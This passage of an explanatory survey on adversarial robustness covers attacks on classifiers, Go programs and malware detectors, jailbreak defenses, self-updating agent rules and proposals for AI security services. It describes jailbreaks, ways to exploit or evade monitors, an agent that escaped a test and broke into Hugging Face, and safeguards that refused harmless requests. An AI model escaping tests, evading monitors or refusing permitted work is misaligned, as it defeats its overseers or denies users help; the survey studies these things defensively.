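ConvNeXt-V2-large had no resistance to small pixel changes, but it did almost as well on the unforeseen attacks as a network that kept 58% accuracy under small pixel changes. Kaufmann and colleagues credit better pretraining and a change in the network's design. They conclude that robustness to small pixel changes and robustness to unforeseen attacks are correlated but distinct.

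Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Their network had 51.4% accuracy against the small pixel changes it had trained on, but 14.9% against an attack that slightly warps the picture. They proved that the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move its logits, the raw scores for each category. Training against pixel changes doesn't directly limit how far warping moves them. When they added a penalty for logit movement during training, accuracy against warping rose to 34.8%.

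Results for text are also uneven. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that training against planted passages protects best against planted passages but usually helps less against altered words. Rerankers, which reorder search results, were sometimes less robust with this training. For reward models, which grade a language model's answers, it protected against altered words better than training on small perturbations did.

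### A contest with no ball

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. Human judges would decide the correct label, so the contest would not need to limit how much attackers could change an image to keep the labels valid. Attackers would see the whole defense, and a single confident mistake would break it.

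In the contest, a defender could answer "abstain" on any suspicious picture, but had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defense to last 90 days would win half of the prize money. The researchers planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, and expected many entries to beat those attacks but not others. They published the rules before holding the contest, so the paper doesn't show how long a defense could last.

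### Programs that must run and signs that a camera must see

A malware detector often works from features, which are numbers that summarize a program, such as how often it calls a certain function. A gradient attack may change these numbers to values that describe a program that can't exist or no longer does its job. For example, malware that steals files might have to stop using the internet to match the new values. Adding harmless code can also change other features in ways the attacker doesn't want. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that these difficulties make attacks on malware detectors much harder than attacks on image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, therefore separates attacks that change only the features from attacks that change the program itself.

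But a capable attacker can overcome these difficulties. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes an automated method that took less than two minutes on average to turn a malicious program into one that got past a hardened classifier. A malware author can also rewrite as much of the program as needed.

Someone who tampers with a road sign can't set individual pixels in a car's camera image. The alteration has to work in different light and from different distances and angles. But it can be large, and Gilmer and colleagues note that the alterations researchers had made to stop signs by 2018 were far from subtle.

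### Does a defender who loses the narrow game also lose the wide one?

Carlini and colleagues argue that a model beaten by tiny changes will almost certainly lose to a freer attacker. This holds if the real attacker can submit every input that the benchmark attacker could, has the same access, and profits from the same mistake, because the real attacker can then copy the benchmark attack. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, for example, a classifier loses as soon as it confidently mistakes a slightly altered bird for a bicycle.

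The argument fails if the attacker can't produce those inputs. The linear detector from the first section scores a malicious file 0.5 above the threshold. An attacker who can use any input in the ball can change all 1,000 inputs by 0.01, which lowers the score by 1.0 and evades the detector. But if the program stops working unless 700 of the inputs stay as they are, the attacker can change only the other 300. Changing those by 0.01 lowers the score by only 0.3, so the detector still catches the file.

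But a real attacker has no reason to stop at 0.01. Changing the same 300 inputs by 0.05 each lowers the score by 1.5, and the file gets through easily. The defender's success depends on how far the attacker can push the inputs that are free to change, which a test inside the ball doesn't measure.

An attacker who fools a classifier may still fail against a real system, because a real defender has more options than a classifier in a benchmark. A voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, and Apple's face unlock checks a depth map as well as a picture.

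### Is the narrow game irrelevant to real conflict?

High accuracy on small perturbations is weak evidence that a model is secure against attackers who aren't limited to them, and the training that produces this accuracy can make some attacks easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. This attacker would need about 16 tries on average against the most robust CIFAR-10 model and about 200 against the best undefended one, which makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images.

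Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weight a model's accuracy with and without attacks by how often they expect attacks. If, of the same two models, the undefended one gets every attacked picture wrong and the robust one gets 75.3% right, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of all pictures are attacks. This also assumes that every attacker stays inside the ball.

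Results about small perturbations are still relevant to real adversaries. Most attackers on images can make small changes, so they could usually exploit a weakness to such changes. Adversarial training also helped somewhat against unforeseen attacks, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 1.6% to as much as 13.9%. The attack methods also work for larger changes, since Kaufmann and colleagues used PGD to choose the snowflakes in their attack.

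The narrow game is also a good test of designers' claims, because the designer has agreed in advance which changes count.

Gilmer and colleagues recommended that researchers also test defenses on kinds of change not used in training, as Kang, Kaufmann and their colleagues later did. An average over such tests can still make a defense look stronger than it is, because an attacker can try several methods and use the most effective one. The ResNet-50 trained against pixel changes averaged 10.0% on the eight unforeseen attacks, but it scored 23.9% against an overlaid wood-grain pattern and 0.7% against overlaid colored polygons.

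## Did these defenders fail because they were static, narrow or short of resources?

Almost every defender that failed in earlier sections was static. Most also did a single job on a small computing budget, so their failures don't show which of these properties mattered. The three can occur separately:

- A general-purpose language model with frozen weights is static. If its owner lets it use any tool and as much computing as each task needs, it is neither fixed-purpose nor bounded.
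- The spam team at a large email company is fixed-purpose. It does nothing but stop spam, but it retrains its filters whenever spammers change tactics and can buy whatever computing it needs.
- The only IT administrator at a small firm is bounded, because she has just 40 hours a week. But she handles everything from passwords to printers, and she learns from each attack.

Every real defender has limited resources, so being bounded is a matter of degree. "Bounded" also covers both limits on computing, which usually weaken a defender, and limits on actions, which can make a system safer, as CaMeL's rules do for an AI agent.

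| Defender | Static? | Fixed-purpose? | Bounded? | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with frozen weights | Yes | Yes, labels pictures | Yes, one quick calculation per picture | Most defenses failed, but adversarial training kept part of its accuracy |
| KataGo, any one version | Yes | Yes, plays Go | Yes, a set amount of search per move | The best adversary against each version won 47% to 97% of games at 4,096 visits |
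| Commercial jailbreak classifier, patched after attacks | No | Yes, blocks harmful exchanges | Yes, little computing per message | Experts still got through, after hours or weeks of work |
| AES | Yes | Yes, encrypts data | Yes, 10 to 14 rounds per block | No practical attack published in 25 years |
| Antivirus with daily updates | No | Yes, detects malware | Yes, runs on the customer's computer | Malware authors can revise a file in private until it passes |
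| CaMeL | Yes | Yes, checks an agent's actions | Yes, limits what the agent may do | Adaptive attacks succeeded in 0% to 1.8% of cases |

All six defenders are narrow and have limited resources, so the table can't show whether a general defender or one with far more resources would have done better. It does show that being static, narrow and limited in resources doesn't guarantee failure, since AES is all three.

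### Which comparisons isolate one property?

A useful comparison changes one property and keeps the others fixed. Tseng and colleagues did this for computing power by playing the same version of KataGo against the same adversary and varying how much KataGo searched. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it was still vulnerable.

Jain and colleagues did something similar for the static property. Language models that remembered earlier attempts lost far fewer contests than models that didn't.

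Other comparisons mix several causes. Each new version of KataGo had trained on more attacks than the one before, but it had also had more training of every kind. CaMeL and PIGuard can protect the same agent on the same tasks, but CaMeL restricts the agent's actions while PIGuard tries to recognize hostile text. AES and an image classifier share all three properties but differ in almost everything else. For example, AES has a secret key and an exact definition of success, and the classifier has neither.

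No comparison on record separates the effect of narrowness from the effects of being static or short of resources. Such a comparison would have to give a specialized defender and a general one the same job and the same computing resources. General ability is not enough by itself, because evolutionary search succeeded in every test against an undefended agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. But that agent was also static, and its main job was to help the user rather than defend against attacks.

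### Drexler's argument for defensive services

The same question arises on a larger scale in proposals to protect society with many limited AI services. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, each with a bounded task. One of his main examples is translation, a task that ends when the system returns the translated text. A translation system might contain more knowledge of history and engineering than any person has without having any goals for the wider world.

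These services are narrow and bounded, but they don't stay static for long. Drexler separates the systems that do a job from the systems that develop them. Development services monitor the deployed versions, collect feedback from many copies, and build and test an upgrade. A deployed translator may stay the same all week and be quite different a year later. Drexler also expects the world's combined AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system, so the limits on each service don't limit what they can do together.

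His case that such services could hold off a hostile general agent has four steps:

1. Developers automate AI research piece by piece, so superhuman services arrive before superhuman agents with broad goals of their own, or could do so if people chose.
2. Defenders use this head start to prepare while nobody opposes them. AI systems design attacks and defenses against each other in simulations. The simulated physics can favor the attackers, while the defenders get a huge advantage in resources.
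3. Defenders deploy the resulting security services in advance. These monitor the physical resources of anyone who might be dangerous, estimate the most harm each could do, and act to prevent it.
4. A hostile agent that appears later may be superintelligent, but it faces superintelligent opponents with far more resources.

Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and warns that the same services could help people build dangerous agents. The head start might also be short, because some people would want an open-ended agent as soon as anyone could build one, for example to earn money for them without supervision.

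The nine rounds of attack and defense in Go were a small version of the second step, and KataGo was still vulnerable afterward. But the attackers used far more computing than the defender, which is the reverse of the advantage that Drexler proposes.

### Could an attacker simply optimize against the services?

The main objection to Drexler's plan is that a service with a known job gives an attacker something to optimize against. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) makes a strong version of this argument about helpers, the AI systems that developers use to train or check a more capable main system. A security service that watches a hostile agent is in a similar position.

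They said they knew of no machine-learning system that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack while solving a non-trivial problem. The attacker doesn't have to be sophisticated. Many algorithms that produce adversarial examples are much simpler than the networks they fool, and the Go adversary started from random weights.

The main system can exploit a helper's errors without having a hostile goal. If developers train it to get high scores from the helper, training will search for outputs that the helper scores too highly. This is why training against a reward model sometimes produces gibberish that gets a high score.

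Using the helper only as a final check is safer but still risky, because developers will be reluctant to abandon an expensive system that fails one check. They will probably adjust it and test it again, and each new test gives a dangerous system another chance to pass.

In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve this problem before AI transforms the economy, 45% that it would happen afterwards, and 35% that it would never happen. They set a low bar, counting the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The figures are personal judgments.

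The objection also weakens one of Drexler's safeguards, having many independent systems check one another. Independence helped the Go programs that the adversary had never practiced against, but a person learned to beat one of them after a few games of trial and error. Services built in similar ways might therefore fail one after another to variations of the same attack.

### What defenders can say in reply

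*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* itself gives several replies. A helper that keeps learning can correct its mistakes if people notice the exploit in time and the exploit doesn't fool them too. This also risks giving the attacker some influence over what the helper learns. Developers can also limit what the main system knows about its helpers.

Another reply is that narrowness can be an advantage. A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly because it can check every possible continuation, so no opponent can exploit it. Go is just as narrow a task but has far too many continuations to check. A task's size may therefore matter more than its narrowness, and a designer who can shrink a defender's job until every case is checkable has a real chance of making it secure.

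Drexler's plan also relies on more than learned judgment. He points to seL4, an operating system kernel with mathematically proven security guarantees, and he calls such guarantees "unhackable". As with a certified image classifier, the proofs hold only under their assumptions. An attacker could still exploit faulty hardware or trick a person with legitimate access.

The strongest recent evidence for the defenders comes from Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, who spent much of his career arguing that attackers have the advantage. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that defenders now seem to have the advantage when the attacker wants a language model's detailed help with a harmful project. An attacker can defeat an image classifier by flipping one label, but getting this kind of help requires the model to understand the request and keep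 helping over thousands of words without a monitor noticing. Gleave added that jailbroken models usually still describe their harmful plans in their written reasoning, where a monitor can read them.

His evidence does not fully support his conclusion. FAR.AI's leaderboard left out attacks that adjust after each refusal. A determined expert can still break the best systems in weeks, and FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

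Gleave's reasoning also applies poorly to a hostile agent. A person who wants help with a weapon needs the guarded model to cooperate for a long time. A hostile agent may already have all the skill it needs and only have to avoid being noticed, which is closer to evading an image classifier or a malware detector. Its opponents also can't count on reading its reasoning if it runs on its own computers.

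Limits on what a model may do can block defensive work as well as attacks. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. OpenAI then had to use an open-weight model to analyze the attack because the closed models refused to help.

### Would more resources have saved them?

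In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides of a conflict spend more, the extra spending in many cases helps the attacker first and the defender later.

Their model of software attacks shows why. A system has N unknown flaws. The attacker spends enough to find A of them, and the defender spends enough to find D and repair them. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is

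S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose the system has 100 flaws and both sides spend the same amount looking for them. If each finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. This assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws.

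Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops attacks there.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a poorly covered point.
- Success at one point is enough for the attack to succeed overall, and an attack that fails everywhere fails overall.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.

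They doubt that the last condition holds for a warship that defends itself with missiles, because large numbers of interceptors would interfere with one another. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each has a 70% chance of hitting. About 9% of the missiles get through, which is 9 out of 100 or 90 out of 1,000, so the ship is worse off when both sides spend ten times as much.

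#### Can a learned defender cover every point?

The Go results fit the first three conditions, since KataGo learned to stop each known trap but a single variation missing from its training could still beat it. There is no sign of the fourth condition, because new variations kept appearing and nobody knows how many more there are.

The defender used so few resources that the experiment doesn't show KataGo could never cover them all. The result might differ if the defender used as many resources as its attackers, or ten times as many. Garfinkel and Dafoe also model only one round of investment. They expect the pattern to hold in longer contests but haven't studied this in depth.

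AES resists attack in a different way. Each extra key bit doubles the attacker's work, so its designers didn't have to find and close every gap in a long list.

More data and computing alone would probably not make image classifiers fully robust, since Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off even with unlimited amounts of both.

#### Larger language models

Three studies measured how a language model's size affects the balance between attack and defense. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. It compared the compute used for adversarial training with the compute an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, doubling the defender's compute forced the attacker to use more, but less than twice as much. Increasing the model's size helped the defender,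 and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending.

The gains from size depended on what the defender had prepared for. Larger spam classifiers also resisted attack text in a slightly different position from the one they had trained on, but no classifier of any size reliably resisted attack text at the start of the message.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar limit. The goal was to reduce the success rate of a gradient attack to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. Larger models needed less computing to reach this goal, as a share of what their original training had used. But when the researchers trained the models against a weaker attack, none reached it.

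*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) tested jailbreaks on versions of the Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Attacks on the larger versions took more computing, but the models' resistance did not improve to the same degree, and the benefit of size depended on the type of attack.

These models are small, and much of the evidence comes from simple tasks such as spotting spam, so the trends may not hold for the largest systems. The results still suggest that more computing alone would not have prevented most of the recorded failures. Many designers had tested or trained against the wrong attacks, and more of the same preparation would have left the same gaps.

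### Which property does the record test?

Researchers have mainly tested static defenders. They let attackers adapt to hundreds of frozen systems but rarely compared the same system with and without updates. The results are strong evidence that a frozen defender that relies on learned judgment will usually lose to a capable adaptive attacker, but much weaker evidence that it loses because it is frozen. AES and CaMeL show that a static defense can hold when its security doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

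The evidence on resources is more limited. More search and larger models made attacks harder without stopping them, but no experiment in the record gave a learned defender far more resources than an attacker that kept adapting. Drexler's argument about well-funded security services concerns that situation, so the record neither supports nor refutes it. The record does count against a cheaper version of his plan, in which a collection of limited services is deployed without first facing serious attacks.

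## Does updating a defender solve the problem?

An attacker who finds a mistake in a fixed model can exploit it for as long as the model is in use. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, called any fixed model a "sitting duck" and argued that defenders must keep changing their models after release. Later experiments partly support his argument. Defenders who learn from attacks can quickly stop a known one, sometimes after a single example, and make new ones harder to find. But attackers still find new ones, and an update can come too late or make the system worse.

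### The argument for a moving target

Goodfellow considers a test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then keeps submitting that input. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier gets 2% of ordinary pictures wrong and the attacker may submit 10,000. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find a mistake and repeats it 9,950 times, so the classifier gets 99.51% of the submissions wrong. To hold that figure to 5%, its error rate on ordinary pictures would have to be about one in 10,000. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it usually raises that error rate.

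Randomizing a model's answers helps only a little. If the probabilities are fixed, an attacker can estimate how often the model gets each picture wrong and repeat the worst one. The model gets a picture wrong at least half the time whenever the right answer isn't its most likely one.

Goodfellow's example of a better defense is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to label one it has already seen. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, and the error rate stays at or below 2%. He meant this only as an illustration. The classifier would refuse legitimate repeats, such as the same email sent to two people, and an attacker could get around it by altering each copy slightly, as researchers later did against defenses that look for near-copies. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect 10,000 different mistakes in private and submit each one once. Goodfellow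 hoped that unpredictable updates to the model would soon make such a copy useless.

Goodfellow's argument against static defenders applies only to those that make mistakes. AES is also static, but it remains secure because attackers have no practical weakness to exploit. Learned models nearly always make some mistakes, so the argument applies to them. Even for these models, Goodfellow doubted that updating the defender would be enough by itself. He suggested also limiting queries, so that attackers can't find mistakes faster than updates remove them.

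### Defenses that adjust to each input

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine image defenses that run an optimization every time they classify a picture. Some alter the picture to undo a possible attack, and others adjust signals inside the network. The designers hoped that adapting to each picture would make these defenses more robust than a network that treats every picture the same way.

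The table covers seven of the nine, all on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to eight brightness levels. The last column gives the same network's accuracy under attack when the extra step is removed.

| What the defense does | Computing per picture | Designers' figure | Under new attack | Without the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes signals through a layer built to settle at a stable point | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
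| Shifts the picture to raise the loss for all categories together | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Shifts the picture to raise confidence in the network's first answer | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shifts the picture toward what a detector rates as unaltered | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Shifts the picture to restore structure typical of natural images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a model of ordinary pictures | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
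| Shifts the picture until two altered copies get similar scores | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |

The first five defenses start from robust networks. Four of them made their network worse, and the fifth did not improve it. The defense that adds and removes noise gained the most, but it used 176 times as much computation and still did worse than every robust network in the table.

The third defense shows most clearly why the extra step added nothing. The step raises the network's confidence in its first answer but can't change that answer, so the boundary between categories doesn't move. It only distorts the scores that many attacks rely on. An attack that used only the final answers reduced accuracy to 66.6% whether or not the step was used.

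Several designers had also tested their defenses mostly on unaltered pictures, which made the results misleading. They attacked the underlying network with AutoAttack and ran the full defense on the resulting pictures. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when its attack fails, and against a robust network it fails on most pictures. For the defense with the stable layer, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy this way and 52.2% with an attack that always returns an altered picture.

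Croce and colleagues call these defenses adaptive, but each one adjusts only to the current image and retains nothing afterward. The rule for adjusting is fixed, so the defenders are static, and an attacker with a copy can run the rule too. Croce and colleagues still see some promise in the approach, if the defender's extra computation could force the attacker to use even more.

### What does each kind of change take away?

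"Updating" can mean several things, and they hinder an attacker in different ways.

| Kind of change | What the attacker loses | What the attacker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Certainty about the result of any one attempt | The ability to average over many draws |
| Optimization on each input | Easy gradients and cheap queries | The ability to rehearse, because the procedure never changes |
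| Learning from observed attacks | The reuse of an attack that the defender has noticed | The first success, and any later one until the defender notices |

Random variation matters most against an attacker who has only one try. Goodfellow's main worry was that an attacker could repeat a success indefinitely, and of these changes, only learning from attacks prevents that.

### Learning from one example

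*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this kind of learning, had impressive results. It ran six published jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that screened users' messages. After a few successful attacks, the researchers updated the defense and measured how often further attacks succeeded.

Their best method began with one successful example of each attack strategy. A language model wrote 1,000 similar attacks for each, and the researchers trained the classifier on these and on harmless requests. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. Without them, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time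 on average, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000.

But Peng and colleagues had fixed the altered versions in advance, so the test was static, and nobody studied the updated classifier to search for a way around it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the updating works might design attacks to exploit it. Even at a 3.2% success rate, an attack would succeed about once in 31 tries.

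### Rules written after each failure

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent that accumulates security rules without retraining. After each task, a judge reads the whole record of what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, a language model turns the failure into a rule for what to check and how to respond. The system organizes these rules from general to specific and adds the most relevant ones to the agent's instructions before its next task.

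Le and colleagues used two automated attack programs, which revised their prompts after seeing the defended agent's responses. The table compares the attack success rate on HarmBench against the system with the rate against the best of four fixed defenses in each case.

| Agent | Attack program | No defense | Best fixed defense | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
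| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The advantage was large on DeepSeek's model, which is easy to attack. On the other two models, it was only 1.6 to 3.4 points in three of the four tests.

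These comparisons don't isolate the effect of updating, because the fixed defenses work differently from the one that updates. Le and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They let the system learn from 100 harmful requests, then either froze its rules or let it keep learning while X-Teaming continued its attacks on GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defense, 13.4% with frozen rules and 9.4% with continued learning. Most of the benefit came from the initial learning, and continued learning lowered the success rate by another four percentage points. Jain and colleagues found similar results in contests between language models.

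The two attack programs, both taken from earlier work, adapted to the defended agent's answers but not to its way of learning. Neither tried to hide harm from the judge or plant bad rules. An attacker who focused on the judge might do much better, since the judge ran on the same model as the agent and might make the same mistakes.

### The Claude Fable 5 patch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous requests. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on June 12 the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos, the version without those safeguards, because of the models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities.

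Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave no more help with malicious work than other public models did. Anthropic (2026) later added that the technique involved only routine defensive work and exposed none of the cyber abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government evidently took it more seriously. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

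Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier for the reported behavior. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

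The 99% figure describes one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show much about a reworked version. AISI, for example, kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's improvements. gmagazine reports that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This secondhand account is weaker evidence than published test results would be.

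Besides patching, Anthropic had set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. In its redeployment statement, it said it had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A wide margin can stop variations that nobody has tried yet, but it also blocks ordinary users' harmless requests every day. In a statement on its biology safeguards, Anthropic said it had expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model the day after launch. The same question soon got a normal answer, so updates can also loosen a defense that is too strict.

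### What can go wrong with updates?

#### Delay

An update stops a new attack only after the defender has noticed the attack, built a fix and released it. Suppose attackers need 27 days after each fix to find another attack, and the defender needs three days to notice and fix it. The system is then vulnerable for three days in every 30, or 10% of the time. If better tools let the attackers find a new attack in three days, the system is vulnerable half the time, even though the defender works as fast as before.

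Amazon's discovery reached people who could act on it, but many discoveries don't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but set their own deadlines and don't promise to act on reports. Google has said such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers warn other affected companies, but it doesn't pay the researchers.

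The 18-day suspension included time for the government's review, so it doesn't measure how long a patch takes. A developer can patch its own service overnight, but not the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

#### Regressions

Engineers freeze models partly because they can test a frozen model thoroughly before release. Goodfellow notes that further training is unreliable and "can often ruin the model". KataGo's defensive training, for example, made it weaker in ordinary games.

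Even the rule-based system became less useful on harmless tasks. Le and colleagues tested the agent on a separate set of these tasks, using 14 rules that the system had learned from harmful requests. The agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it refused 5.1% of the tasks, up from none. When the system kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. The judge had mistaken some legitimate tasks for harmful ones, and the rules written in response then blocked similar tasks. A loss of two to four points may be acceptable once, but a defender who updates every week needs to check that the losses don't accumulate.

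#### Poisoned feedback

A defender that learns from what users send lets attackers influence what it learns. For example, if a spammer fills obvious spam with a rival company's name, a filter that learns from rejected mail may start blocking the rival's real messages. An attacker could also try to keep the defender from learning from a successful attack. In the system that Le and colleagues built, only failures that the judge recognizes produce new rules, so the system doesn't learn from harm that the judge misses.

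In some research, poisoned memories compromised self-improving agents across later sessions. A developer can reduce this risk by having people approve each change, or by testing every update on a fixed set of cases that attackers can't influence. Both measures slow updates.

#### Attacks that need to work only once

Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. It suits attacks that need many exchanges, because the developer has a chance to step in before much damage is done.

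Goodfellow contrasts a face-recognition gate with a fake-image detector. An attacker at the gate has to turn up in person, and a guard may arrest them after one failure. An attacker trying to get a fake picture past the detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts. As soon as one passes, they can spread it widely, and people will find it more convincing because it passed the detector. Updating the detector the next day would not undo that.

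### Can updates make attacks too expensive?

Vassilev's proof about guardrails has problems, but his practical case for updating them doesn't depend on it. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describes his plan. Testers look constantly for new attacks, developers strengthen the guardrails after each discovery, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack gets through. The aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Vassilev accepts that this may be expensive and provides only partial security.

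Updates have made attacks harder in some tests. In a run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended DeepSeek agent, and half of those successes took three rounds or fewer. Against the self-evolving version it succeeded on ten, and those successes took a median of 11.5 rounds, which is still little work for a program. In Go, training new adversaries still took little compute compared with training KataGo, even after several updates. No one has yet shown that updating a learned defense can make a well-funded attacker give up.

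The defender may not need to make attacks that expensive, because faster updates also reduce what an attack is worth. Suppose a new jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and earns a criminal $100 a day until the developer blocks it. If the developer takes 18 days, the criminal earns $1,800, a profit of $800. If it takes three days, the criminal earns $300 and loses $700, although the jailbreak was no harder to find.

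This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who gets the full value on the first day, such as a thief who tricks an agent into one large payment. Against such an attacker, the operator has to limit how much one successful attack can gain. For example, a bank could wait a day before sending large payments ordered by an AI agent, so that someone can cancel a fraudulent one.
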